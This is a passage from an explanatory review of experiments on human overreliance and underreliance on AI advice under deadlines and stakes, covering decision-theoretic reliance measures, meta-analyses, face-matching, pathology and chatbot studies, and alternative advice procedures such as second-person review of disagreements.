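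The ten-to-one weighting is an assumption that people may reasonably disagree with. Instead of choosing a single weighting, an analyst can report the one at which the conclusion changes. Here the advice increases the loss if a wrong attack is more than four times as bad as a missed threat, and reduces the loss if a wrong attack is less than four times as bad.

The measured effect of advice also depends on the share of aircraft that are hostile. Suppose 20 of the 100 aircraft were hostile, and officers with advice attacked 6 of the 80 harmless ones and missed 1 of the 20 hostile ones, compared with 5 of 80 and 5 of 20 without advice. If officers made errors at the same rates where only one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, advice would increase wrong attacks from about 62 to 74 per thousand aircraft and reduce missed threats from 2.5 to 0.5. Accuracy would now fall too, from 93.6 to 92.5 per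 cent. This is only a rough projection, because officers might become more cautious when threats are rare. But an experimenter who makes threats common to collect enough data can make an adviser look better than it would be in use.

What the adviser should recommend also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a missed threat, the officer should fire only when the chance that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. A system built to be right as often as possible will label an aircraft hostile whenever that chance is above 50 per cent. At 70 per cent, the label is probably correct, but if a missed threat counts as a loss of 1, firing has an expected loss of 3 and holding fire an expected loss of 0.7. An officer who treats the label as a recommendation to fire will therefore sometimes fire when holding fire has the lower expected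 loss, even if the system works as designed.

### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

A loss may be high because the officer follows the system too often, or because the officer follows it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. The loss alone doesn't distinguish these problems, but *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate them. Guo, Wu and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it judges each choice by how it turned out. Their standard is instead what a rational decision-maker would have done with the same information.

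They begin with the reliance level, which is how often a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They then compare the person's average payoff with three others:

- The rational baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person's own judgement, whichever is higher.
- The rational benchmark is the payoff of someone who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how reliable each is in cases of that kind, and always picks the better bet.
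- The mis-reliant benchmark is the highest payoff possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person did.

Reliance loss is the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, and comes from following the AI too much or too little. Discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual payoff, and comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the rational benchmark and the rational baseline, which is the most that combining human and AI judgement could add.

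In an invented example, an officer and a system disagree about 100 aircraft. On 50 clear radar tracks, the system is right 90 per cent of the time. On 50 cluttered tracks, it is right 30 per cent of the time, and the officer is right the rest of the time. The officer follows the system 70 times, regardless of track type.

| Way of deciding | Times the system's answer is chosen | Expected right decisions |
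|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system (rational baseline) | 100 | 60 |
| Follow it on clear tracks only (rational benchmark) | 50 | 80 |
| Follow it on all clear tracks and 20 cluttered ones (mis-reliant benchmark) | 70 | 72 |
| The officer's actual decisions | 70 | 54 |

The officer falls 26 decisions short of the benchmark. Following the system too often accounts for 8 of these, and failing to distinguish the tracks accounts for 18. Dividing each number by the possible gain of 20 gives a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.9. The officer needs to learn which tracks the system misreads. Telling the officer to trust the system less could make matters worse, because if the officer followed it only 50 times, still at random, the reliance level would be ideal but the expected number of right decisions would fall to 50.

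Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people improving on the AI, however well they used its advice.

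The payoff can include penalties for any kind of error, so an analyst could penalise a wrong attack ten times as heavily as a missed threat. Estimating the rational benchmark is harder. If every case is unique, a simulated decision-maker that is given the results can match each case to its correct answer, which makes the benchmark too high and overstates people's discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this higher estimate in their main analysis, then grouped similar cases to get a more conservative one and reached the same conclusions. Both estimates assume a decision-maker who takes in all the information perfectly. Nobody can do that under a deadline, so some of the measured discrimination loss may be unavoidable.

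### The cost of the advice itself

Advice also takes time to consider. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, add a charge for this. They consider an expert who makes a decision and then hears from an AI, and they calculate the expected loss in each case as:

expected loss = *p* × (loss if the expert accepts the advice) + (1 − *p*) × (loss if the expert keeps the first decision) + α

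Here *p* is the chance that the expert accepts the advice, and α is the loss from resolving a disagreement, added only when the advice contradicts the expert. False alarms and missed threats can have different losses.

In the example of the 100 radar contacts, if a wrong attack were only twice as bad as a missed threat, advice would reduce the loss from 15 to 13. But if the system contradicts the officers 12 times, and the time spent on each disagreement counts as a fifth of a missed threat, the disagreements add 2.4 to the loss. The total with advice is then 15.4, so the officers would do slightly better without it.

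So an adviser should sometimes keep quiet. Contradicting the expert is worthwhile only if the expected improvement from accepting the advice, multiplied by the chance that the expert accepts it, is greater than α. Even excellent advice can fail this test if the expert almost always rejects it. Wolczynski and colleagues built an adviser that withholds advice in such cases, and report that it added more value than advisers designed only for accuracy. They tested it in simulations based on data about human behaviour, so the result still needs to be confirmed with people making live decisions.

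A fixed penalty for each disagreement is also too simple for an emergency, since each disagreement leaves less time to resolve the next. Selective advice is risky too, because users may treat silence as agreement and make errors of omission, as the students in Skitka's study did.

### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known baseline for how well people and AI perform together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

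Because the experiments used different scores, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 when people chose among fixed options. When they created something, the combination did better by 0.19, though this could be due to chance.

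The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Both patterns appear in one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they were right 90 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the adviser. If the errors were independent, someone who chose correctly in every disagreement would have scored about 95 per cent on the birds and 88 per cent on the reviews, so people came much closer to making full use of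 the advice on the birds.

People usually decided better with AI advice than alone, so these averages do not show that advice usually harms decisions. The comparison with the person alone is the relevant one when law or ethics requires a person to decide. The shortfall against the better performer measures the benefit that people failed to obtain. It may be slightly exaggerated, because a performer picked after the results are known may have done better partly by luck. The results also varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not test whether time pressure explained the variation.

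A later update found much the same for generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the studies, extract the data and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results included a measure of the AI alone, and in these the combination fell short of the better performer by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 after outlying experiments were removed. The 0.35 shortfall is larger than the one in the earlier analysis, but the ranges overlap and the tasks differ, so it does not show that people have become worse at using AI.

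The update also found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained itself, whereas the earlier analysis found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in new experiments, because studies with explanations may differ in other ways. Smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI, which may mean that the average of 0.53 is too high. The automated method also adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI system agreed with 90 per cent of the initial screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include. It found no errors in the figures extracted from 30 papers, but the researchers say larger, independent checks are still needed.

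## Experiments that impose deadlines or raise the stakes

Researchers have studied how urgency affects the value of advice by varying the time limit or the payment for accuracy. Participants matched faces, estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, solved puzzles and answered questions about films. None of them voted on an emergency measure, so the results apply to the legislator only by analogy.

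### Less time to look at the evidence

Passport officers may have 40 to 70 seconds to process each traveller. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment on a simplified version of the job. The researchers asked 129 people in the United States to judge whether the two photographs in each of 78 pairs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants then gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

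| Faces visible for | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain (points) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |

The first-answer figures follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. People changed their identification more often when they had less time, and because the system was usually right, their accuracy improved more. They still finished well below the 92.3 per cent they would have scored by always agreeing with the system.

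People who saw the faces for only two seconds made more mistakes, so the system contradicted them more often, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. This explains much of the increase in changed answers. If people's mistakes were independent of the system's, it contradicted them in about 39 per cent of the two-second trials and 35 per cent of the ten-second trials. If every change was also towards the system's answer, people switched in about 45 per cent of disagreements in the two-second trials and 42 per cent in the ten-second trials, so time pressure made them only slightly more willing to defer.

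Wrong advice from the system cut participants' accuracy by 44 per cent of its starting level under high pressure and 31 per cent under low pressure, but that difference could be chance because the system made only two errors at each speed. Participants' confidence had a clearer effect. Those who called their first answer a guess changed it to match the system in 30 per cent of trials when the system was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. Those who said they were definitely right changed it in 6.7 per cent of trials in both cases.

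Experts also gave advice more weight when they had less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an AI. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown on half the images. The AI was a working model, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

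The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that counts changes in any direction, and some estimates would probably have changed over two weeks even without advice. But the rise was similar, from 0.41 to 0.48, in a separate analysis that took direction into account.

The AI's advice reduced the typical error in experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But clinicians often need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25 per cent. In 38 of 560 assessments, experts moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. They moved from the wrong side to the correct side in only 29. Advice can therefore reduce the average error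 and still change more decisions from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The harmful reversals occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The errors were larger under time pressure, ending an average of 27.8 points from the truth instead of 19.4. But with only 19 widely scattered errors in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so it is a less firm result than the increase in the weight of advice. Rosbach and colleagues report it only as a description of their sample.

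### Seeing the advice first

The face-matching participants and the pathologists all answered on their own before they saw the advice. An officer whose screen labels an aircraft as soon as it appears has no earlier answer to fall back on. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared showing advice immediately with showing it after people had given their own answer.

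The participants played doctors who prescribed medicine to sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. One medicine was best, a second was acceptable and the others were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 per cent of puzzles, the acceptable one in 20 per cent and a wrong one in 20 per cent. An acceptable medicine earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 0.70. Some participants had a 60-second countdown on each puzzle that turned red at zero, but they could keep working after that.

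In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. The timer did not measurably increase how often they followed flawed advice. But people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either entirely with the timer or entirely without it.

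| | Average score, untimed → timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed → timed | Flawed advice followed, untimed → timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown at the start | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure clearly increased overreliance when people saw the advice at the start. The increase was smaller and less certain when they answered before seeing it. "Flawed" advice here includes recommendations of the acceptable medicine, so some participants may have checked a recommendation, found that the medicine worked and stopped looking for a better one. That is a milder failure than accepting a medicine that would not work.

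Whether it is better to show advice at the start or after people give their own answer depends on what they do with the time they save. Under the timer, people who saw the advice at the start earned about 1.08 points a minute, compared with 0.83 for those who answered first. A clinic with a long queue might reasonably choose speed, but an officer with three minutes to identify one aircraft gains little by deciding 14 seconds sooner and has more reason to avoid overreliance.

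People who often followed flawed advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without the timer. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed flawed advice. The group that followed it less often scored higher than both the AI and the people without advice, while the other group did not reliably beat both. This comparison could be circular, since people who accept fewer bad recommendations will usually score higher. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

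### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School describe three experiments that tested what people do when they can consult a chatbot that is often wrong. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). The paper adds AI as System 3, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as influencing today's decisions as much as the other two. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself.

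The experiments test something narrower than the theory. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and were free to ignore its advice. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

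In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 laboratory participants had the chatbot. They opened it on slightly more than half the questions. After opening it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while people who had it answered 71.0 per cent correctly where it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent where it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it.

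The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves. A participant who had already settled on 10 cents before the chatbot gave the same answer would count as having followed it. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Even so, the chatbot raised average accuracy to about 51 per cent despite being wrong about half the time, because people working alone were wrong more than half the time.

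### What the 30-second limit did

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each question and 257 people as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on every question except one, which was placed at random and showed how well they did alone. The researchers scored a question as wrong if time ran out.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
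| Followed correct answers after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong answers after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Answered correctly without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Answered correctly with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The 30-second deadline did not make people more likely to open the chatbot or follow its wrong answers. People followed its correct answers less often under the deadline, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the deadline changed how well they told correct answers from wrong ones. Some participants may have run out of time, since they had to open the chat, type a question, read the reply and enter an answer.

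Another result in the same paper seems to contradict this. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that time pressure multiplied the odds of cognitive surrender by 3.19. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true increase could be close to zero.

The two results differ mainly because the pooled analysis compares following the chatbot's wrong answer with both rejecting it and finding the correct one. Under the deadline, the share of cases in which people did both fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 per cent. The share in which they rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent. The share in which they followed the chatbot therefore rose by only about 4 points. The deadline mostly reduced people's ability to correct the chatbot and did little to make them more willing to believe it.

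The chatbot could still make a large difference to people who used it. Under the deadline, those who opened it at least twice scored 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 32.6 per cent for timed participants who answered alone. These users chose to consult the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their scores.

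### Payment and feedback

The third experiment tested whether people would check more carefully if they were paid for correct answers. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and gave 238 of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants also learned after every question whether they had been right. The rest received neither the payments nor the feedback.

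With payment and feedback, people rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0 per cent without them. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6. They had become better at telling good advice from bad; if they had simply distrusted the chatbot more, they would have rejected more of its correct answers too. This fits Shaw's view, reported in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that using AI is not irrational and that the key issue is knowing when it helps a person think and when it does the thinking for them.

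People still followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw. Those with payment and feedback gained nothing on average from the chatbot, answering 64.2 per cent of questions correctly without it and 63.3 per cent with it. People without payment or feedback improved from 42.4 to 49.6 per cent when they had the chatbot. Effort had already made the first group better at the puzzles, so such an unreliable chatbot could do little to improve their results.

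The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because the same people received both. The difference matters because an officer in a real emergency has every reason to be accurate but doesn't get to judge seven similar aircraft in a row and learn the correct answer after each. If feedback was mainly responsible, the result supports realistic training before an emergency but doesn't show that high stakes alone make people careful during one.

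### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether an AI adviser makes people less likely to hold back when they are unsure, as an officer can by making another radio call or a legislator can by abstaining or asking for a delay. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

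The researchers chose questions that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In experiment 1a, participants could ask the live model questions. In 1b, they could request advice, which was a wrong answer the researchers had generated in advance. Experiments 2 to 4 added payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically.

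| Experiment | Participants | Payment for accuracy | Questions declined without AI | Questions declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Payment made little difference in experiment 2. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that participants had forgotten about it, so in experiment 3 they reminded people of the payments before every question. The paid participants then declined more often, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it. Paid participants with AI also requested advice on fewer questions (4.5 out of six instead of 5.3), and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 per cent. Without AI, accuracy was 27 or 28 per cent whether or not people were paid.

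Declining would often have been the better choice. If the accuracy figures in experiment 3 cover all six questions, paid participants with AI lost an average of about 6 cents a question, while those without AI lost about half a cent. Yet people with AI were more confident. In experiment 2, when there was no payment, people with AI reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

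Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on how accurate participants believed the AI was. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong, and people who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere might well have thought so. Their mistake would then have been to overestimate the AI's accuracy on this type of question.

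The experiments show that a ready answer can remove people's hesitation when hesitation would have protected them. They don't show how often an AI would mislead people in practice. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried several stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often correct on the others. Declining also carried no penalty in these experiments, whereas a ship that waits may be hit.

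In an experiment on spotting spam reviews, researchers used pay and time limits to vary the pressure on people, and also varied the explanations they received from the AI. Some combinations of pressure and explanation improved people's use of the AI's advice, and others worsened it.

### Why the findings on time pressure differ

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. The next table instead uses the same data to show how much the deadline lowered performance with and without advice.

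| Experiment | Time limit | Quality of the advice | Cost of time pressure without advice | Cost with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 2 seconds to see the faces instead of 10 | Right 92.3% of the time | 4.8 points of accuracy | 2.2 points |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice at the start | 60-second timer instead of none | Average score of 0.70 | 0.15 of score | 0.03 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown instead of none | Highly accurate on about half the images | 1.7 points more error | 0.5 points more |
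| Shaw and Nave | 30 seconds instead of no limit | Wrong about half the time | 14.3 points of accuracy | 13.0 points |

A deadline makes people less accurate but doesn't change the adviser's accuracy, so good advice should help more when time is short. The face-matching results support this directly, and the alien-puzzle results are consistent with it. The difference among the pathologists could be due to chance. Hua and colleagues cite similar findings from medical X-rays and luggage screening, where automated aids offset some of the harm from time pressure.

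Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave much less protection from the deadline, only partly because some of its answers were wrong. In their pooled data, the deadline lowered people's scores by about 13.5 points even on questions where the chatbot was set to be right, the same drop as without the chatbot. Many participants never opened it, and those who did had to use some of their 30 seconds to ask for advice, whereas advice already on the screen can save time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the drop on those questions was 8.7 points.

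The effect of a deadline also depends on when it falls. When people have little time to study the evidence before advice arrives, their first answers are worse, so the adviser has more mistakes to correct. Having little time to reconsider afterwards may reduce reliance on the advice, because people keep the answer they already have. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Cao and colleagues in which cutting the time before the advice did not consistently increase reliance, while cutting the time after it usually reduced reliance. When the advice comes first, people can take it as their starting point, and if they are hurried they have less time to move away from it. That would explain why overreliance in the alien puzzles rose most when the recommendation was there from the start.

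The findings disagree partly because researchers measured different things. Hua and colleagues measured changed answers, Rosbach and colleagues measured movement towards an estimate, and Swaroop and colleagues measured agreement with flawed recommendations. Only agreement with flawed recommendations directly measures overreliance, and it rose clearly in one arrangement of one experiment.

The officer can most safely infer that a good adviser is likely to help on average under a short deadline, although its mistakes become harder to catch. The legislator can infer less, because none of these deadlines was longer than about a minute. The experiments do not show what happens when someone has five hours to read a long bill and could check one clause but not all of them.

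### How much was at stake

The payments in these experiments were small. Swaroop and colleagues paid $7 for taking part and $3 more to the best performer in each group. Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents an answer, and Marcoccia and colleagues offered 10 cents. The pathologists handled images from public datasets, so no patient's treatment depended on their estimates. Small rewards did change behaviour, which suggests that some overreliance comes from a lack of effort. But the effect of 20 cents can't be scaled up to predict how people behave when lives are at risk, because fear and responsibility may change what they notice as well as how hard they try. Experiments on simulated decisions to kill come closer to those conditions.

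People who work in emergencies can describe the conditions that these experiments leave out. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States about their current technology and the AI tools they might use. The clinicians thought AI could improve coordination, training and triage (sorting patients by urgency). They worried about unreliable systems, legal liability, privacy and losing professional autonomy. They also feared that AI would miss the context of a case or slow their work.

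The interviews record clinicians' opinions about AI, so they cannot show whether advice would improve the clinicians' decisions. They suggest that underreliance may be a bigger problem in the field than in a laboratory. Hou and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical staff disregarded tools they found cumbersome or did not trust. A participant in an online experiment has little else to attend to, whereas a paramedic may be treating a patient, listening to the radio and watching for danger at the same time.

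Hou and colleagues describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well, remembered the case less well and performed worse overall. The clinicians in the interviews spoke of "falling to the level of training". An unfamiliar AI adviser whose advice needs careful interpretation would therefore be hardest to use under high stress.

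Emergency crews also depend on a shared understanding of what is happening. Hou and colleagues argue that if an AI monitors a patient's vital signs, paramedics may become slower to notice changes themselves, as happens to operators who passively watch other automated systems. If only one crew member receives the AI's advice, crew members could also end up with different understandings of the patient's condition. The experiments on time pressure could not detect that problem because each participant worked alone.

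## Experiments that change how the advice is given

Designers who can't make the AI more accurate or extend the deadline can still choose when its advice appears, what comes with it and who sees it. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people under a timer overrelied on the advice less when they answered before seeing it, but they took longer. Other researchers have tried a wider range of designs, though few imposed a deadline.

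### Advice at once, on request or after a first answer

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that varied when people saw an AI's verdict on whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs in half the trials and had to press a key to see it in the other half. They pressed the key in 27 per cent of those trials. Their overall accuracy was much the same either way, because skipping the verdict helped them avoid its mistakes but also meant they missed correct advice. When they asked for the verdict, they agreed with it more often than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure, and people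 who are unsure are less able to notice a mistake.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could sometimes request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it in 13 per cent of trials, and when they did, they were less likely to follow the verdict. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided and for a score when they doubt the verdict. The score did not improve accuracy. People who asked for it did worse when the verdict was right, although they may have asked for it on the hardest pairs.

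The third experiment tested a procedure in which people answer before seeing the AI's verdict, with 86 participants. In one condition, they judged each pair on their own and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer. The table converts the percentages that Kokje and colleagues report into results per 1,000 decisions.

| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
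|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts rejected | 56 | 40 |
| Wrong verdicts seen and accepted | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong verdicts that matched the person's own answer | – | 19 |
| Final decisions right | 923 | 932 |

Both arrangements beat having no advice, and the difference between them could be due to chance. When the AI disagreed with them, people followed 59 per cent of its right verdicts and 16 per cent of its wrong ones, so they told right from wrong advice much better than the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. But in 19 cases per thousand the person and the AI made the same mistake, and nothing prompted a second look.

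Under this procedure, people judge every case unaided and give a second answer in only about 15 per cent of cases. The extra time therefore depends mainly on how long a person takes to judge a case alone.

Asking for a judgement about the advice itself may have the opposite effect. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, had 192 people, including students at a graduate school for military officers, play imagery analysts. A simulated AI labelled objects in each picture and was right 48 per cent of the time, though participants didn't know this. Some had to agree or disagree with the labels, while others only acknowledged them. After a wait of 5 to 35 seconds, all of them rated how likely they would be to leave the decision to the AI in future.

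Those who had agreed or disagreed were more willing to delegate. If the question had only recorded an opinion they already held, asking it should have made no difference. Humr and Canan model the effect with mathematics from quantum theory, but people may simply feel more in control of a tool once they have judged it. The effect did not weaken steadily as the wait grew longer. The experiment measured willingness to delegate, so it can't show that decisions got worse, but it suggests that a "confirm" button is a poor substitute for asking people what they think before the advice appears.

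### Sending disagreements to a second person

People who answer first often cling to their answer when the AI contradicts them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare ordinary advice with a procedure that takes the disagreement out of that person's hands. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree, and it has three steps:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, without seeing each other's answers.
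2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without the AI's influence, and that answer is final.

The second person doesn't have to decide whether the AI is trustworthy, only what the right answer is. Suppose there are two options, both people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all errors are independent. Then:

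tree accuracy = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*h*² + *a*(1 − *h*)*h*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. Subtracting *h* leaves *h*(1 − *h*)(2*a* − 1), so under these assumptions the tree is right more often than a single person whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

In the earlier example, a person working alone is right 70 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent accurate AI, the tree raises this to 86.8 per cent, almost exactly what the person achieves with advice. With a 50 per cent accurate AI, advice lowers the person's accuracy to 57.5 per cent, while the tree leaves it at 70.

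Real errors are not independent, so Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. The researchers paired people's unaided judgements in every possible way, calculated the decision the tree would have produced for each pair, and compared the results with the decisions of people who had received advice.

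The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). The tree needed a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases.

The tree gained mostly because it didn't require people to change their minds. When the AI correctly contradicted someone, people receiving advice switched only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the second person in the tree sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. The tree did worse when the AI contradicted someone and was wrong. People receiving advice kept their correct answer in 80 per cent of these cases, but the second person in the tree was right in only 47 per cent, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

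The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the differences that Berger and colleagues report stayed the same as the AI got worse, the tree would lose its advantage over advice when the AI's accuracy fell to about 53 per cent. A good system's accuracy could fall that low in an emergency unlike anything in its training data.

Accuracy also doesn't show which errors the tree prevents. The tree caught more of the true positives, such as actual cancers, in all ten datasets, but it was better at correctly identifying negatives in only half of them. An officer who considers a wrong attack ten times as bad as a missed threat can't assume that the tree would reduce the total harm from errors.

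In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the tree beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate third of people and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third. But it usually did worse than advice when the second person came from the least accurate third. A hospital or a ship would therefore do best to keep its most skilled people for the disputed cases.

A deadline can rule the procedure out. Suppose that each person needs two minutes to judge an aircraft, and that a third of cases go to a second person. Every disputed case then takes four minutes, which is longer than the officer's three, even though the average is two minutes and 40 seconds. The procedure can meet the deadline in those cases only if a second qualified person is already studying the same track, which doubles the labour. Berger and colleagues used recorded judgements, so nobody had to find a colleague, and no second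 person knew that the case was in dispute.

The legislator has time to use the tree, but it is less useful for this decision. Two clerks and an AI could use it to establish whether the emergency powers expire, but not to settle the vote, because the second person would then be voting in the legislator's place.

Judgements can be kept separate and still not be independent. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes people who gave an AI's reading of a chest X-ray too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its reading made people less accurate. The tree keeps people from giving the AI too little weight, but it still ends the case as soon as two answers based on the same image agree.

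### Panels of AI advisers

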